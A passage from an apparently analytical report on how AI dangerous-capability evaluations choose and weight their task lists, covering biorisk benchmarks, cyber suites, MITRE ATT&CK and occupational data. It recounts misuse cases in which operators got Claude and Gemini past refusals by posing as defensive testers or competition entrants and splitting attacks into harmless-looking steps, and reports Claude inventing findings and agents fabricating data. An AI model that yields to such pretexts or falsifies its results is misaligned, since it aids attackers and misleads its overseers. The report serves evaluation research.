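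The answers were usually accurate but often incomplete. On scales from 0 to 10, they averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for the danger of making them public. The researchers then counted how many answers reached 6, their threshold of concern for a cautious evaluator, and how many reached 8, their threshold for an evaluator willing to accept more risk.

| Share of answers at or above the level | 6 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |
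|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger if public | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a fairly low biological risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ at the cautious level and A− at the other. These grades are less reliable than the table because they average in a looser combined measure, and the paper's overall figures for that measure do not match its figures for the separate categories.

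The 10% amounts to about 94 answers, and how worrying that is depends partly on which tasks they concern. They might give an attacker only fragments if they are scattered across the inventory, but if they all concern one difficult and essential task, they could be the kind of hidden danger the framework was meant to reveal. The hierarchy makes it possible to check this, but the published results are broken down only by category, not by task. They also do not separate answers that would help a novice from those that would help a government programme, although differences between attackers were one of the reasons for building the framework.

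The category figures are still useful for judging the hypothetical 24% suite. In this pilot, about 8% of answers on choosing the pathogen and 10% of those on production reached 6 on all three scales, so a suite limited to those two categories would have come close to the overall 10%. It would have missed the two categories where the model gave the most help, weaponisation (16%) and delivery (14%).

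The experts judged uplift by reading answers, which nobody tried to use. The researchers discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. They report that this moved the medians by less than 2%, but it makes the experts appear to agree more than they did.

### Lists of knowledge and lists of jobs

According to Ackerman and colleagues, the closest earlier benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), these questions cover topics such as virus engineering and the history of biological weapons, and serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in general.

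WMDP's questions are based on knowledge areas rather than tasks, so it is hard to say how much of a harmful project they cover without first matching them to an inventory like the one for bacteria. Gekker and colleagues also criticise its pass-or-fail scoring. Some of its cyber questions require a system to follow a procedure through to its output, and a system that gets 90% of the way before making a mistake scores zero, the same as one that makes no progress. Still, a program can mark all 1,273 biology answers in moments, which made WMDP practical to repeat on each new model, at least until scores on such question sets rose.

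OpenAI has used a set of long-form questions, built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, that falls between a set of facts and a full inventory. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes it as covering five stages of creating a biological threat, from forming the idea to release. A related multiple-choice set covers the same stages, and some of its answers may require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. A list of five stages is easy to cover because it is so coarse. Five questions, one per stage, would cover the whole list, but they could cover at most 5 of the 117 tasks in the bacterial inventory, or about 4%.

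*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents with software tools on three kinds of complete task: designing pieces of DNA for assembly, getting around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and programming a laboratory robot. A program scores the agents' output, so experts do not have to read it.

One of the ABC-Bench researchers' design principles is that a benchmark's tasks should correspond to steps in a single harm pathway, so that results on the separate tasks can contribute to an estimate for the whole pathway. ABC-Bench covers only part of a pathway. The researchers sketch an illustrative four-step pathway, and two of its steps resemble tasks in the benchmark.

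Multiplying the scores on the three tasks does not give an agent's chance of completing all three. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00, which multiply to about 0.73. But the scoring gives partial credit for each criterion that an answer meets, and an answer that meets most of them can still be useless in practice. The agents also did each task separately, so a mistake in one could not affect the next.

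For comparison, Liu and colleagues paid biologists to do the same tasks without AI. Each had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in all. Their average scores on the three tasks were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20, and every AI model with a usable score beat the median human on each task. On the task about suppliers' checks, the comparison includes only four of the eight models, because three refused every time and another refused about 90% of the time.

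The human scores probably understate what biologists can do. All three tasks were set as programming problems, and several participants made coding errors. A biologist designing DNA would normally use dedicated software or work by hand. However, the participants had an earlier version of the instructions with more biological hints. The researchers accept that a better comparison would let people work as they usually do.

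They also tested one task in the laboratory. A human assistant gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, photographs of a robot's workspace and the instructions for a standard DNA assembly kit. The assistant then ran the code the model wrote and returned any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments.

The model did better in the laboratory than it had in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model did not always check its code thoroughly in the simulator, while in the laboratory a person kept returning errors until the code ran. If so, the proxy task understated what the model could do with a little human help. The laboratory test is encouraging evidence for the robot task, but it used a routine technique, and the other two tasks had no equivalent test.

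### What the experts may miss

As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who worked on the bacterial inventory had ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the contributors relied on past cases and general reasoning to imagine what attackers would do. Ackerman and colleagues argue that specialists who have assessed real threats for governments probably know more about the history of these weapons than most attackers do. This makes the list less likely to omit a familiar route. Their knowledge is less helpful for finding unusual routes, which an attacker may have stronger personal or ideological reasons to look for than they do. The researchers acknowledge this, citing Barnett and Thiergart, and do not think benchmarks are sufficient without red teaming.

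The non-experts could do little about missing tasks because they joined after the experts had finished the list, and they wrote queries for the tasks already on it. Red teaming gave people another chance to think of new tasks, but the researchers linked the resulting prompts to the same list.

A second, independent list would be a better check. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and seeing how many animals appear in both, and the same arithmetic works for tasks. Suppose one team lists 100 tasks and another lists 90, with 75 in common. The estimated total is

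100 × 90 / 75 = 120.

Together the teams have listed 100 + 90 − 75 = 115 tasks, so about five are probably missing from both lists. This estimate is too low if the teams tend to overlook the same tasks, because their lists will then overlap more than independent lists would. Experts with similar training may well overlook the same tasks, and the ten who reviewed the bacterial schema all started from the same draft. The estimate also doesn't measure how important the missing tasks are.

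Another approach is to start from official documents and rely less on experts' imagination. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological design tasks, derives eight risk categories from the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, American executive orders and the EU's AI Act. Outsiders can check these categories against the original texts. But official texts mostly describe dangers that governments have already recognised, and two computational biologists still had to lead the scenario design.

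Outside reviewers could find some of the gaps, but secrecy makes that difficult. For example, critics can see that the bacterial schema has a category for acquisition, but they cannot check whether its 24 tasks are the right ones. Liu and colleagues publish the prompts for two of their three tasks but withhold the prompt for the third, which concerns suppliers' checks. Each decision is easy to defend by itself, but together they have the effect that Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* complains about: methods and results are often so opaque that outsiders cannot know what a test measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, doubts that the risk of spreading dangerous information fully explains the secrecy.

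Letting vetted reviewers see the tasks is a reasonable compromise, as long as some of them are independent of the project and can publish their conclusions. Researchers could also release more numbers without releasing the tasks. For instance, a count of essential tasks in each category would help an attacker very little and would replace the invented figures in the coverage example with real ones.

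Task lists also become outdated. The ten experts tried to choose tasks that would stay relevant for five years, and the broad categories may last much longer. The queries and prompts are more likely to become outdated because they assume that a person asks questions and then does the work. If an AI agent does part of the work itself, nobody may need to ask those questions. The agent also needs skills that a question-and-answer test does not measure, such as choosing suitable software and noticing when the output is wrong.

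This matters most for biological design tools, which are AI models that work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary text. Ackerman and colleagues state that their benchmark does not account for language models that use such tools or run automated laboratories. According to *DRYLAB-Bench*, current evaluations do not measure the extra risk from design tools, so its tests include workflows in which the language model can use them. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where most of the ABC-Bench team works, has a separate test called ABLE, in which an agent uses biological AI tools to design proteins. After a correction for refusals, one pre-release model performed about as well on ABLE as the leading models, but it refused so often that SecureBio could not analyse the results much further.

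When such tools change how a task is done, the bacterial framework's structure means that only the affected tasks and elements need updating. The experts' ratings of how much AI could help will probably need revising first, because they describe the AI models of 2025. The prompts need regular checks even when the tasks stay the same, because a prompt is no longer a good test of uplift once an ordinary search can answer it.

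## Task lists drawn from records of real attacks

Cyberattacks are common enough that evaluators can study real ones instead of imagining how they unfold. Security companies investigate break-ins, and AI developers report how criminals and spies have used their products. Evaluators can build a task list from these records or use them to look for gaps in a list that experts wrote from a threat model.

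### The attack chain and MITRE ATT&CK

Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, describes an attack as a chain of seven stages. Attackers first study the target (reconnaissance) and prepare malicious software or other material (weaponisation). They get it to the target (delivery) and use a weakness to make it run (exploitation). They then set up lasting access (installation) and a channel for controlling the compromised system from outside (command and control). Finally, they pursue their goal, such as stealing data or shutting down a service (actions on objectives).

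The chain helps defenders by showing them several points where they could stop an attack. As a task list, it is almost as coarse as OpenAI's five stages of creating a biological threat.

MITRE ATT&CK is a much more detailed catalogue. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, first used it internally in 2013 and released it to the public in 2015. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the part covering business networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. It also lists 178 groups of attackers and 57 of their campaigns.

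MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as based on real-world observations, so an entry normally describes something an attacker has been seen doing. But the number of entries under a tactic does not show how difficult the tactic is or how often attacks fail at it. Evaluators who want to weight the techniques need other evidence.

ATT&CK's categories also change. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes how the defence evasion tactic was split into two, stealth and defence impairment. A suite with a single challenge on avoiding detection covered the old tactic but covers at most one of the new ones, so any claim to cover ATT&CK needs to specify the version.

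### From 12,000 incidents to 50 challenges

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) explains how a team at Google DeepMind used records of real attacks to decide what to test. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. They want to track how AI changes the cost of a fixed basket of attacks.

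To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. This material includes the Gemini activity of known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. They also used a CSIS list of major incidents and the case files of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. They chose seven representative attack chains:

- phishing
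- malicious software, such as ransomware
- flooding a service with traffic
- intercepting communications
- attacking the database behind a website
- exploiting a flaw that the software's maker does not know about
- planting malicious code in web pages

The researchers favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion is a forecast, so expert judgement affects the list. The seven attack chains also overlap, since a ransomware attack can begin with phishing.

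Ten offensive security experts at Google then studied 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards to find the bottlenecks. For each stage, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

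| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

These shares can serve as weights in the coverage formula. A suite that tested only reconnaissance and weaponisation would cover about 55% of the cost, while one that tested only delivery and exploitation would cover only about 18%, although each would cover two of the seven stages, or 29%.

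The weights are rough. Only one or two experts made the first estimates for each attack, though when there was only one, a second expert later commented. The 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation alone accounts for much of the figure for actions on objectives, which falls to 11% without it. The costs are also estimates for a skilled professional, and a novice might be unable to complete a stage that takes a professional an afternoon.

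A more basic problem is that all 13 attacks had, or could have had, a very high impact. Such cases are good evidence about which steps take a lot of resources, but not about which ones usually defeat attackers. To learn where attempts fail, the researchers would also need records of attackers who gave up, which are rare.

The researchers took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security evaluation company. In some, the AI system must find and use a flaw in one machine or service. In others, it must work without setting off security software or reach a broader goal in a simulated network. All use the capture-the-flag format, and the system can issue up to 30 commands per challenge. The framework's last step is to score how much an AI system could lower the cost of attacks. The researchers present this score as an aim and mostly report solve rates.

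The researchers first tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often failed because it made small errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations on a generic plan. The researchers judged that it could not give attackers a breakthrough. The model dates from December 2024, so its results don't indicate how current systems would do on the same challenges.

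The breakdown by skill is less dated. The model solved 40% of the challenges on operational security (hiding an attack and who is behind it), 30% on writing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. Most published tests concentrated on exploiting flaws, where the model did worst. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators were neglecting evasion, obfuscation (disguising malicious code) and persistence (keeping access), where AI showed significant potential.

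This conclusion rests on small numbers. The percentages match 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, for a total of 11 solved challenges. A second success at exploiting flaws would have doubled that score. The operational security challenges may also have been easier for an error-prone model because, as the researchers suggest, they depended less on long sequences of perfect commands.

The neglected skills, evasion and persistence, matter most during installation and command and control, the two stages with the lowest estimated costs in the cost survey. If evaluators use the survey to set priorities, these skills will rank near the bottom. But the experts were estimating the cost of repeating attacks that had worked. For an attacker who would otherwise be caught, help with staying hidden could be worth far more than the hours it saves.

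### One challenge per technique

The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) is based on ATT&CK instead of a set of attack chains. Its designers state that its 15 challenges together cover every tactic in the 2024 version of the catalogue. They wrote new challenges so that AI models could not have memorised the answers, and they kept the four hardest private.

That version had 14 tactics, 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. Coverage therefore depends heavily on the level at which it is measured. For tactics, the designers' figure is 14 of 14, or 100%. For techniques, they count 14 of 202, or about 7%. If every technique and sub-technique counts as a separate entry, 15 challenges can cover at most

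15 / (202 + 435) = 15/637 ≈ 2.4%.

The same calculation with the October 2026 catalogue gives 15/706, or about 2.1%. The designers acknowledge that the suite needs to cover many more techniques, and they invited others to contribute.

Even the 100% figure depends on how the challenges are labeled. The benchmark's overview assigns them to only 13 tactics and leaves out resource development, the work of acquiring or building what an attack needs. But elsewhere the paper links one challenge to a technique that ATT&CK lists under that tactic. Labeling takes judgment, and a challenge that requires several skills could reasonably be labeled in more than one way.

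One challenge per technique would still be thin coverage, because each technique includes many different tasks. The same technique can be easy on an old, unprotected machine and very difficult on a well-defended one. Suppose a technique has ten equally common variants and an AI system can handle five of them. A single challenge would make the system look either fully capable or incapable, depending on which variant the designer chose. With five different variants chosen at random, the system would have only a 1 in 252 chance of passing all five challenges.

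3CB's generous scoring rule adds to the problem. A model counts as capable of a challenge if it succeeds in any attempt under any setup tried. Its designers chose this rule because a determined attacker could also try many setups. But the result then depends on the number of attempts, which ranged from 10 to 228 across combinations of model and challenge. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of passing in 10 independent attempts and a 99% chance in 228.

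According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and security, GPT-4o completed all 15 challenges, with a success rate of 73%. The survey's table lists the perfect score under "COV", apparently short for coverage. But that score measures how much of the suite the model completed, and the suite contains almost none of the individual techniques in ATT&CK.

### Testing linked stages

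A suite could include every technique in ATT&CK and still not test whether an AI system can link them into an attack. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites CAIBench, a collection of cybersecurity tests, as evidence that scores on isolated tasks do not reliably predict success in a complete operation.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, built a suite to test this. The working draft of its *CyScenarioBench* describes three levels. A task is a single skill, a path is one sequence of steps, and a campaign is a complete attack with several possible routes. An AI system might be able to do each task but choose a bad path, or follow a path well but fail to change course when that path stops working.

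Irregular begins with a real incident and works out what the attackers decided, what limited them and what their surroundings were like. It turns this into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. It then builds a simulated organisation in which the same decisions arise. The organisation can have working websites, security monitoring and simulated employees, some more suspicious than others. In some scenarios, the AI system has to extract information from recordings of meetings.

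Basing a test on a whole attack campaign keeps the order of events and the dependencies between them, which a list of techniques leaves out. It can also show where a system fails, for example by misjudging what it has already achieved. But a campaign takes far more work to build than a single challenge, so a suite of campaigns will include fewer kinds of attack. UK AISI's simulated network involves the same trade-off.

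Irregular argues that testing skills separately underestimates risk because it hides failures to combine them. Hiding those failures seems more likely to overstate risk, since a system that cannot combine its skills is less dangerous than its separate scores suggest. Separate tests could underestimate risk in other ways, for instance if a system makes many errors but recovers from them well.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that AI models cannot learn them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios resemble the incidents they are based on. Irregular acknowledges that its simulations cannot fully reproduce real organisations, that its measures of how errors build up are still crude, and that the suite does not yet fully address several AI agents working together.

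### Checking the lists against recorded misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

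The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They relied mostly on freely available security tools. The unusual part was how much of the sequence the AI agents managed by themselves, so a longer list of techniques would have added little. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its work. A test of separate skills could easily miss both this autonomy and these errors. The account rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and outsiders have had little to check it against.

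Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a person who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Claude helped decide which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The report also describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, and then to do the work.

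Google's threat intelligence staff reported in November 2025 that they had found malware that queried an AI model while running. They also described a user whom Gemini first refused to help, then helped after the user claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition. The claim was plausible because the same task can appear in a competition and in a crime. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that malicious users were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them.

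MITRE's October 2026 release adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, along with new techniques that involve AI. MITRE can add new kinds of attack to the catalogue, but only after they have been carried out and reported.

The table compares the kinds of task in these records with the published descriptions of four suites: DeepMind's suite, 3CB, CyScenarioBench and *PACEbench* (2025). *PACEbench* tests attacks from start to finish and includes targets behind working defences.

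| Kind of task | Recorded misuse | Suites that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Researching organisations, their staff and known flaws | Google's records, GTG-1002 | DeepMind's suite, 3CB, CyScenarioBench |
| Finding and using software flaws | Google's records, GTG-1002 | All four |
| Writing or adapting malicious software | Google's records | DeepMind's suite |
| Avoiding detection or keeping access | Google's records | DeepMind's suite, 3CB, CyScenarioBench |
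| Linking the stages of an attack | GTG-1002 | CyScenarioBench, PACEbench, and DeepMind's suite in part |
| Deceiving people | Google's records, Anthropic's fraud cases | CyScenarioBench |
| Judging which stolen data are valuable | Google's records, Anthropic's extortion case | None clearly |
| Deciding how much to demand from a victim | Anthropic's extortion case | None |
| Getting and keeping a job under a false identity | Anthropic's fraud cases | None |

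3CB has a challenge labelled as phishing, but the simulated victim follows every link it receives, so the AI system does not have to persuade anyone.

The untested tasks at the bottom of the table have little to do with hacking. They involve reading documents, estimating what a company can afford and doing a job competently. Security specialists listing dangerous skills might well leave them out. An occupational inventory is more likely to include them, although the NICE Framework, which describes cybersecurity jobs, would cover only some of this work.

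Records of real attacks are most useful when they reveal tasks that experts did not think of. They can also show that attackers rarely use a method that researchers find fascinating. And they provide a better second list for the overlap calculation used to estimate missing tasks, because a criminal's choices do not depend on what specialists remember.

Some gaps in the table don't need a new test. AI systems already read documents and draft messages well, so they might score near the maximum on a new test of those skills as soon as it was released. Evaluators could instead assume that the system can do these tasks and state that assumption. It would be a mistake to leave the tasks out of the risk estimate because no suite includes them.

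### What the records leave out

Records include only the misuse that somebody noticed. Suppose attackers ask an AI system for help with two kinds of task, 1,000 times each. If the developer detects 40% of the requests for one kind and 4% for the other, its records will contain 400 cases of the first and 40 of the second. An evaluator who weighted tasks by these counts would treat the first kind as ten times as common.

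Dual-use tasks are probably among the hardest to detect, because the requests look like ordinary work. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how much wording matters. The two researchers, who work at Cisco, wrote 100 requests for help with tasks based on ATT&CK. They wrote each request twice, once with the malicious purpose stated and once as a neutral technical question.

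When the purpose was stated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied 64%, 68% and 81% of the time. With neutral wording, the figures rose to 93%, 99% and 90%. These figures measure refusals by older models, not detection by a developer's security staff, but the staff face the same ambiguity. The researchers point out that nobody can reliably classify such a request without knowing more about the person asking. Records of misuse may therefore be weakest on the tasks that dual-use evaluations are supposed to cover.

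A developer also sees only its own users' activity. DeepMind's analysis of Gemini activity covers known hacking groups, whose habits may differ from those of ordinary criminals. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't appear in any developer's logs. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected attackers to prefer open-weight models if these stayed about as capable as closed ones, because their safeguards are easier to remove. If the most careful attackers have already switched, the published cases overrepresent less careful ones.

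The 12,000 instances in DeepMind's analysis are also attempts, and many were as simple as looking up a published flaw. A large count shows that attackers wanted help with a task, but not that the AI system made a difference. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and striking cases make better reports than routine ones.

Finally, the records describe past methods, which reflect human attackers' limits on time, patience and skill. Attacks that nobody thought worth attempting might become practical with an AI system that lacks those limits. To cover that risk, evaluators still need experts who can think of attacks that have not happened yet.

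### Who would use the capability, and with what effect

Lukošiūtė and Swanda have a broader objection to cyber evaluations. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates its frequency and consequences. In their view, a capability evaluation identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate. It does not show whether attackers would adopt the capability, or how much harm would follow if they did.

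Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it lowers their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little skill or helps them get past defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it lets people attack who could not before. A ranking based on these factors can be the reverse of one based on a capability test.

In an invented example, one AI capability doubles an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 20%, but only 1% of attackers use it. Another raises the chance from 10% to 12%, and 80% use it. Among 1,000 attackers making one attempt each, the extra successes are

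10 × 0.10 = 1 and 800 × 0.02 = 16.

The first would rank as more dangerous on a test of capability alone, although the second causes sixteen times as many additional successes. If each success with the first did 50 times as much damage as one with the second, the first would be more dangerous overall. The risk model by Murray and colleagues can account for adoption because it includes the number of attackers and of attempts, but their experts had to estimate how AI would change both.

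Phishing is the paper's main real example. AI systems can write convincing emails cheaply, and ChatGPT made this ability widely available in late 2022. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. An industry group's count fell suddenly that year, and the group linked the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free internet addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing.

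They also cite the security researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers deliberately make some messages obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a message sounds can measure the wrong skill. But the phishing figures count attacks, not losses, so they might not reflect a shift towards fewer, better-targeted messages. The researchers mention slow adoption as another possible explanation.

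The researchers apply their framework to the 100 neutral requests, of which the three models answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Despite these results and the high compliance rates, they rate the risk as only moderate because the help saves some time on known methods, does not allow attacks on a much larger scale and is of limited use to a complete novice. These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and another analyst could use the same framework and disagree.

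The researchers' own test also has uneven coverage, with 23 requests related to defence evasion but none related to getting into a system, moving from one machine to another or acquiring resources. They chose tasks they could describe in detail and grade automatically. Getting into a system, for instance, depends too much on the target to make a good short question.

The main objection to Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Both writers accept that frameworks like theirs will miss important factors, but reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities.

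The objection has grown stronger since the paper appeared in early 2025. The paper treats attackers' use of AI mainly as asking a chatbot for help with small tasks, but by September of that year Anthropic had detected the group GTG-1002 using AI agents for most of an espionage campaign. Evaluators who waited for evidence that attackers were using AI this way before building a test of linked stages would have started after the attacks had begun.

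## Task lists drawn from occupational data

Some of the tasks in recorded misuse are also part of ordinary jobs. The extortionist who used Claude to analyse victims' finances needed much the same help as a credit analyst deciding whether a bank should lend to a company. Evaluators can therefore also look for tasks in lists of what people do at work. This section uses the lists in O*NET, which covers the American economy, and the NICE Framework, which covers cybersecurity.

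### How O*NET and the NICE Framework describe work

The U.S. Department of Labor's O*NET database describes occupations using surveys of workers and of experts who know the job. Each occupation has a set of task statements, which briefly describe what people in that occupation do. For example, one statement for credit analysts is about studying financial records to judge the risk of a loan. O*NET also records how often people do each task and how important it is to the job. It rates every occupation on 35 general skills, such as programming and critical thinking.

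*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 task statements, or about 20 per occupation. The statements are grouped into a hierarchy of broader activities. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,087 detailed activities, 332 intermediate ones and 41 general ones. Coverage depends heavily on the level at which it is measured, as it does with ATT&CK, the equivalent list of attackers' activities. A suite with one task for each general activity would cover all 41 general activities but about 0.2% of the task statements.

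NIST, the American standards agency, maintains the NICE Framework. NIST's *What Is the NICE Framework?* (2025) defines the framework's three kinds of statement. Task statements describe work to be done, while knowledge and skill statements describe what a person needs to know or be able to do to complete it. Groups of statements make up work roles, which are areas of responsibility rather than job titles. A legal adviser or a project manager can have a cybersecurity work role alongside other duties.

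NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) lists 962 task statements, 693 knowledge statements and 556 skill statements. The framework had 41 work roles after a major revision in March 2025, and v2.2.0, released in April 2026, added one for managing risks in technology supply chains.

The reference guide *NICE Framework v2.2.0* lists 205 statements for the defensive cybersecurity role: 124 on knowledge, 38 on skills and 43 on tasks. A claim to cover the framework could therefore mean very different things. For example, a multiple-choice quiz with a question on every knowledge statement would cover 60% of the role's statements but none of its tasks.

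The framework used to include more work that resembles attacking. In March 2025, NIST removed two categories with 12 work roles (*NICE Framework Components v2.0.0*, 2025). One of those roles involved penetrating targeted networks, and others involved choosing and studying targets. The reason was administrative, since these are military and intelligence roles under American law and the Defense Department keeps them in its own framework. NIST withdrew 275 of the 789 statements associated with the removed roles and kept the rest, mostly because other roles use them or might later.

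This revision could raise a suite's coverage even if no one adds an item. If a suite tests 94 defensive tasks that all remained after the revision, its unweighted coverage rises from 8.7% to 10.0%, because the total number of task statements fell from 1,084 to 942. An evaluator worried about attacks would have reason to think the suite had, if anything, become less relevant to the list, since the missing tasks are the ones closest to the threat. That evaluator should also use the Defense Department's framework.

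### From a list of jobs to a set of tests

Researchers can't write a good test for every O*NET task, so they begin by narrowing the list. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) studied which job tasks American workers would like AI agents to take over. They kept only tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least once a month. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, about 11% of the 18,796 task statements that Wang and colleagues count.

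Excluding hands-on and rare tasks is sensible in a study of office work, but these tasks matter in a study of misuse. Software agents cannot do hands-on laboratory work, but they can coach a person through it. Rare tasks matter because an attacker may need to do a difficult step only once.

Wang and colleagues built on this filter to compare AI agents with human workers. They labelled the skills that the 2,131 tasks require and chose five groups that they thought AI could automate: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Of the 2,131 tasks, 71.9% involve these skills. The researchers then assembled 16 test tasks, such as checking attendance records, predicting share prices and designing a company's web page. Each comes with instructions, the necessary files and software, and a program that checks the work at several stages. They took some tasks from an existing benchmark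 that simulates a software company, and wrote others because that benchmark had too little writing and design work.

The researchers report that the test tasks cover between 70.1% and 95.2% of employment, depending on the skill. For each skill, they identified the occupations whose requirements the tasks represent, then divided employment in those occupations by employment in all occupations that use the skill. The result is a share of workers, so it does not mean that the suite tests 95% of the tasks these workers do, or that an AI system with a perfect score could do 95% of their work.

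An invented example shows how far apart these figures can be. Suppose three occupations use data analysis and employ 600,000, 350,000 and 50,000 people. A suite has one task that represents the first occupation and one that represents the second, so its employment coverage is

(600,000 + 350,000) / 1,000,000 = 95%.

If each occupation has ten different data-analysis tasks, the suite covers 2 of the 30 tasks, or about 7%. If only the smallest occupation does work that could help someone build a weapon, the suite covers none of the work that matters most. Specialised dual-use work often employs few people, so employment weights tend to make gaps like this look small.

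The study's comparison of 48 freelancers with four agent setups on the same 16 tasks also shows why evaluators should look at how a system reached its answer. The agents were much faster and cheaper, but their work was worse. Some made up data to produce a plausible result, and some that could not read a file they had been given used a different one instead. A test that checks only whether a finished spreadsheet exists and has the right columns would give these agents credit for work they had not done. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do this less, but tests should still be designed to catch it.

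Somerstep and colleagues automated the writing of tests. They matched O*NET tasks to software services that AI agents can use, then had an AI model, Kimi K2.5, write workplace requests that combine three tasks from one occupation. This produced almost 5,000 scenarios, but they draw on only 130 tasks in nine occupations, or about 0.7% of the task statements in O*NET. Many scenarios combine the same tasks and services in different ways, which could help to show whether a result depends on one particular combination.

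In the main test, Kimi K2.5 was evaluated on tasks it had written itself. It made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly, and an AI judge gave it an average of 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow. Kimi also simulated the tools and, in a second version of the test, a user who answered the agent's questions. Simulation makes the tests inexpensive to run, but a model simulating a database may accept a command that a real database would reject, so the scores are weak evidence about work with real software.

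### Eighteen kinds of work

Occupations are often too broad to describe what a test measures. A high score in "software engineering" may come entirely from fixing bugs, although engineers also clarify what users want and review other people's code. Labels such as "summarisation" are too narrow, since summarising a document is only one part of most jobs. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose 18 work activities as a level in between in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*.

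The researchers started from O*NET's task statements for occupations that need a moderate to high level of preparation. With help from an AI model, they removed tasks that were mainly manual, performative or routine clerical work, which left 12,464. For the next step, they applied a stricter filter and rewrote the remaining 8,372 statements without profession-specific vocabulary. A language model then converted each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for statements with similar meanings. An algorithm grouped the embeddings into 108 clusters, which the researchers and a panel of experts merged into broader activities. The panel rejected versions with 38, 39 and 16 activities before accepting one with 18.

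To see whether the activities also fit another catalogue, the researchers used a language model to sort 5,826 entries from ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations. It placed 98.3% of them in one of the 18 activities. The table shows the number of O*NET tasks in each activity and the activity's share of both catalogues.

| Work activity | O*NET tasks | Share of O*NET tasks | Share of ESCO entries |
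|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1,732 | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Administration | 1,517 | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Design | 992 | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Inspection | 963 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
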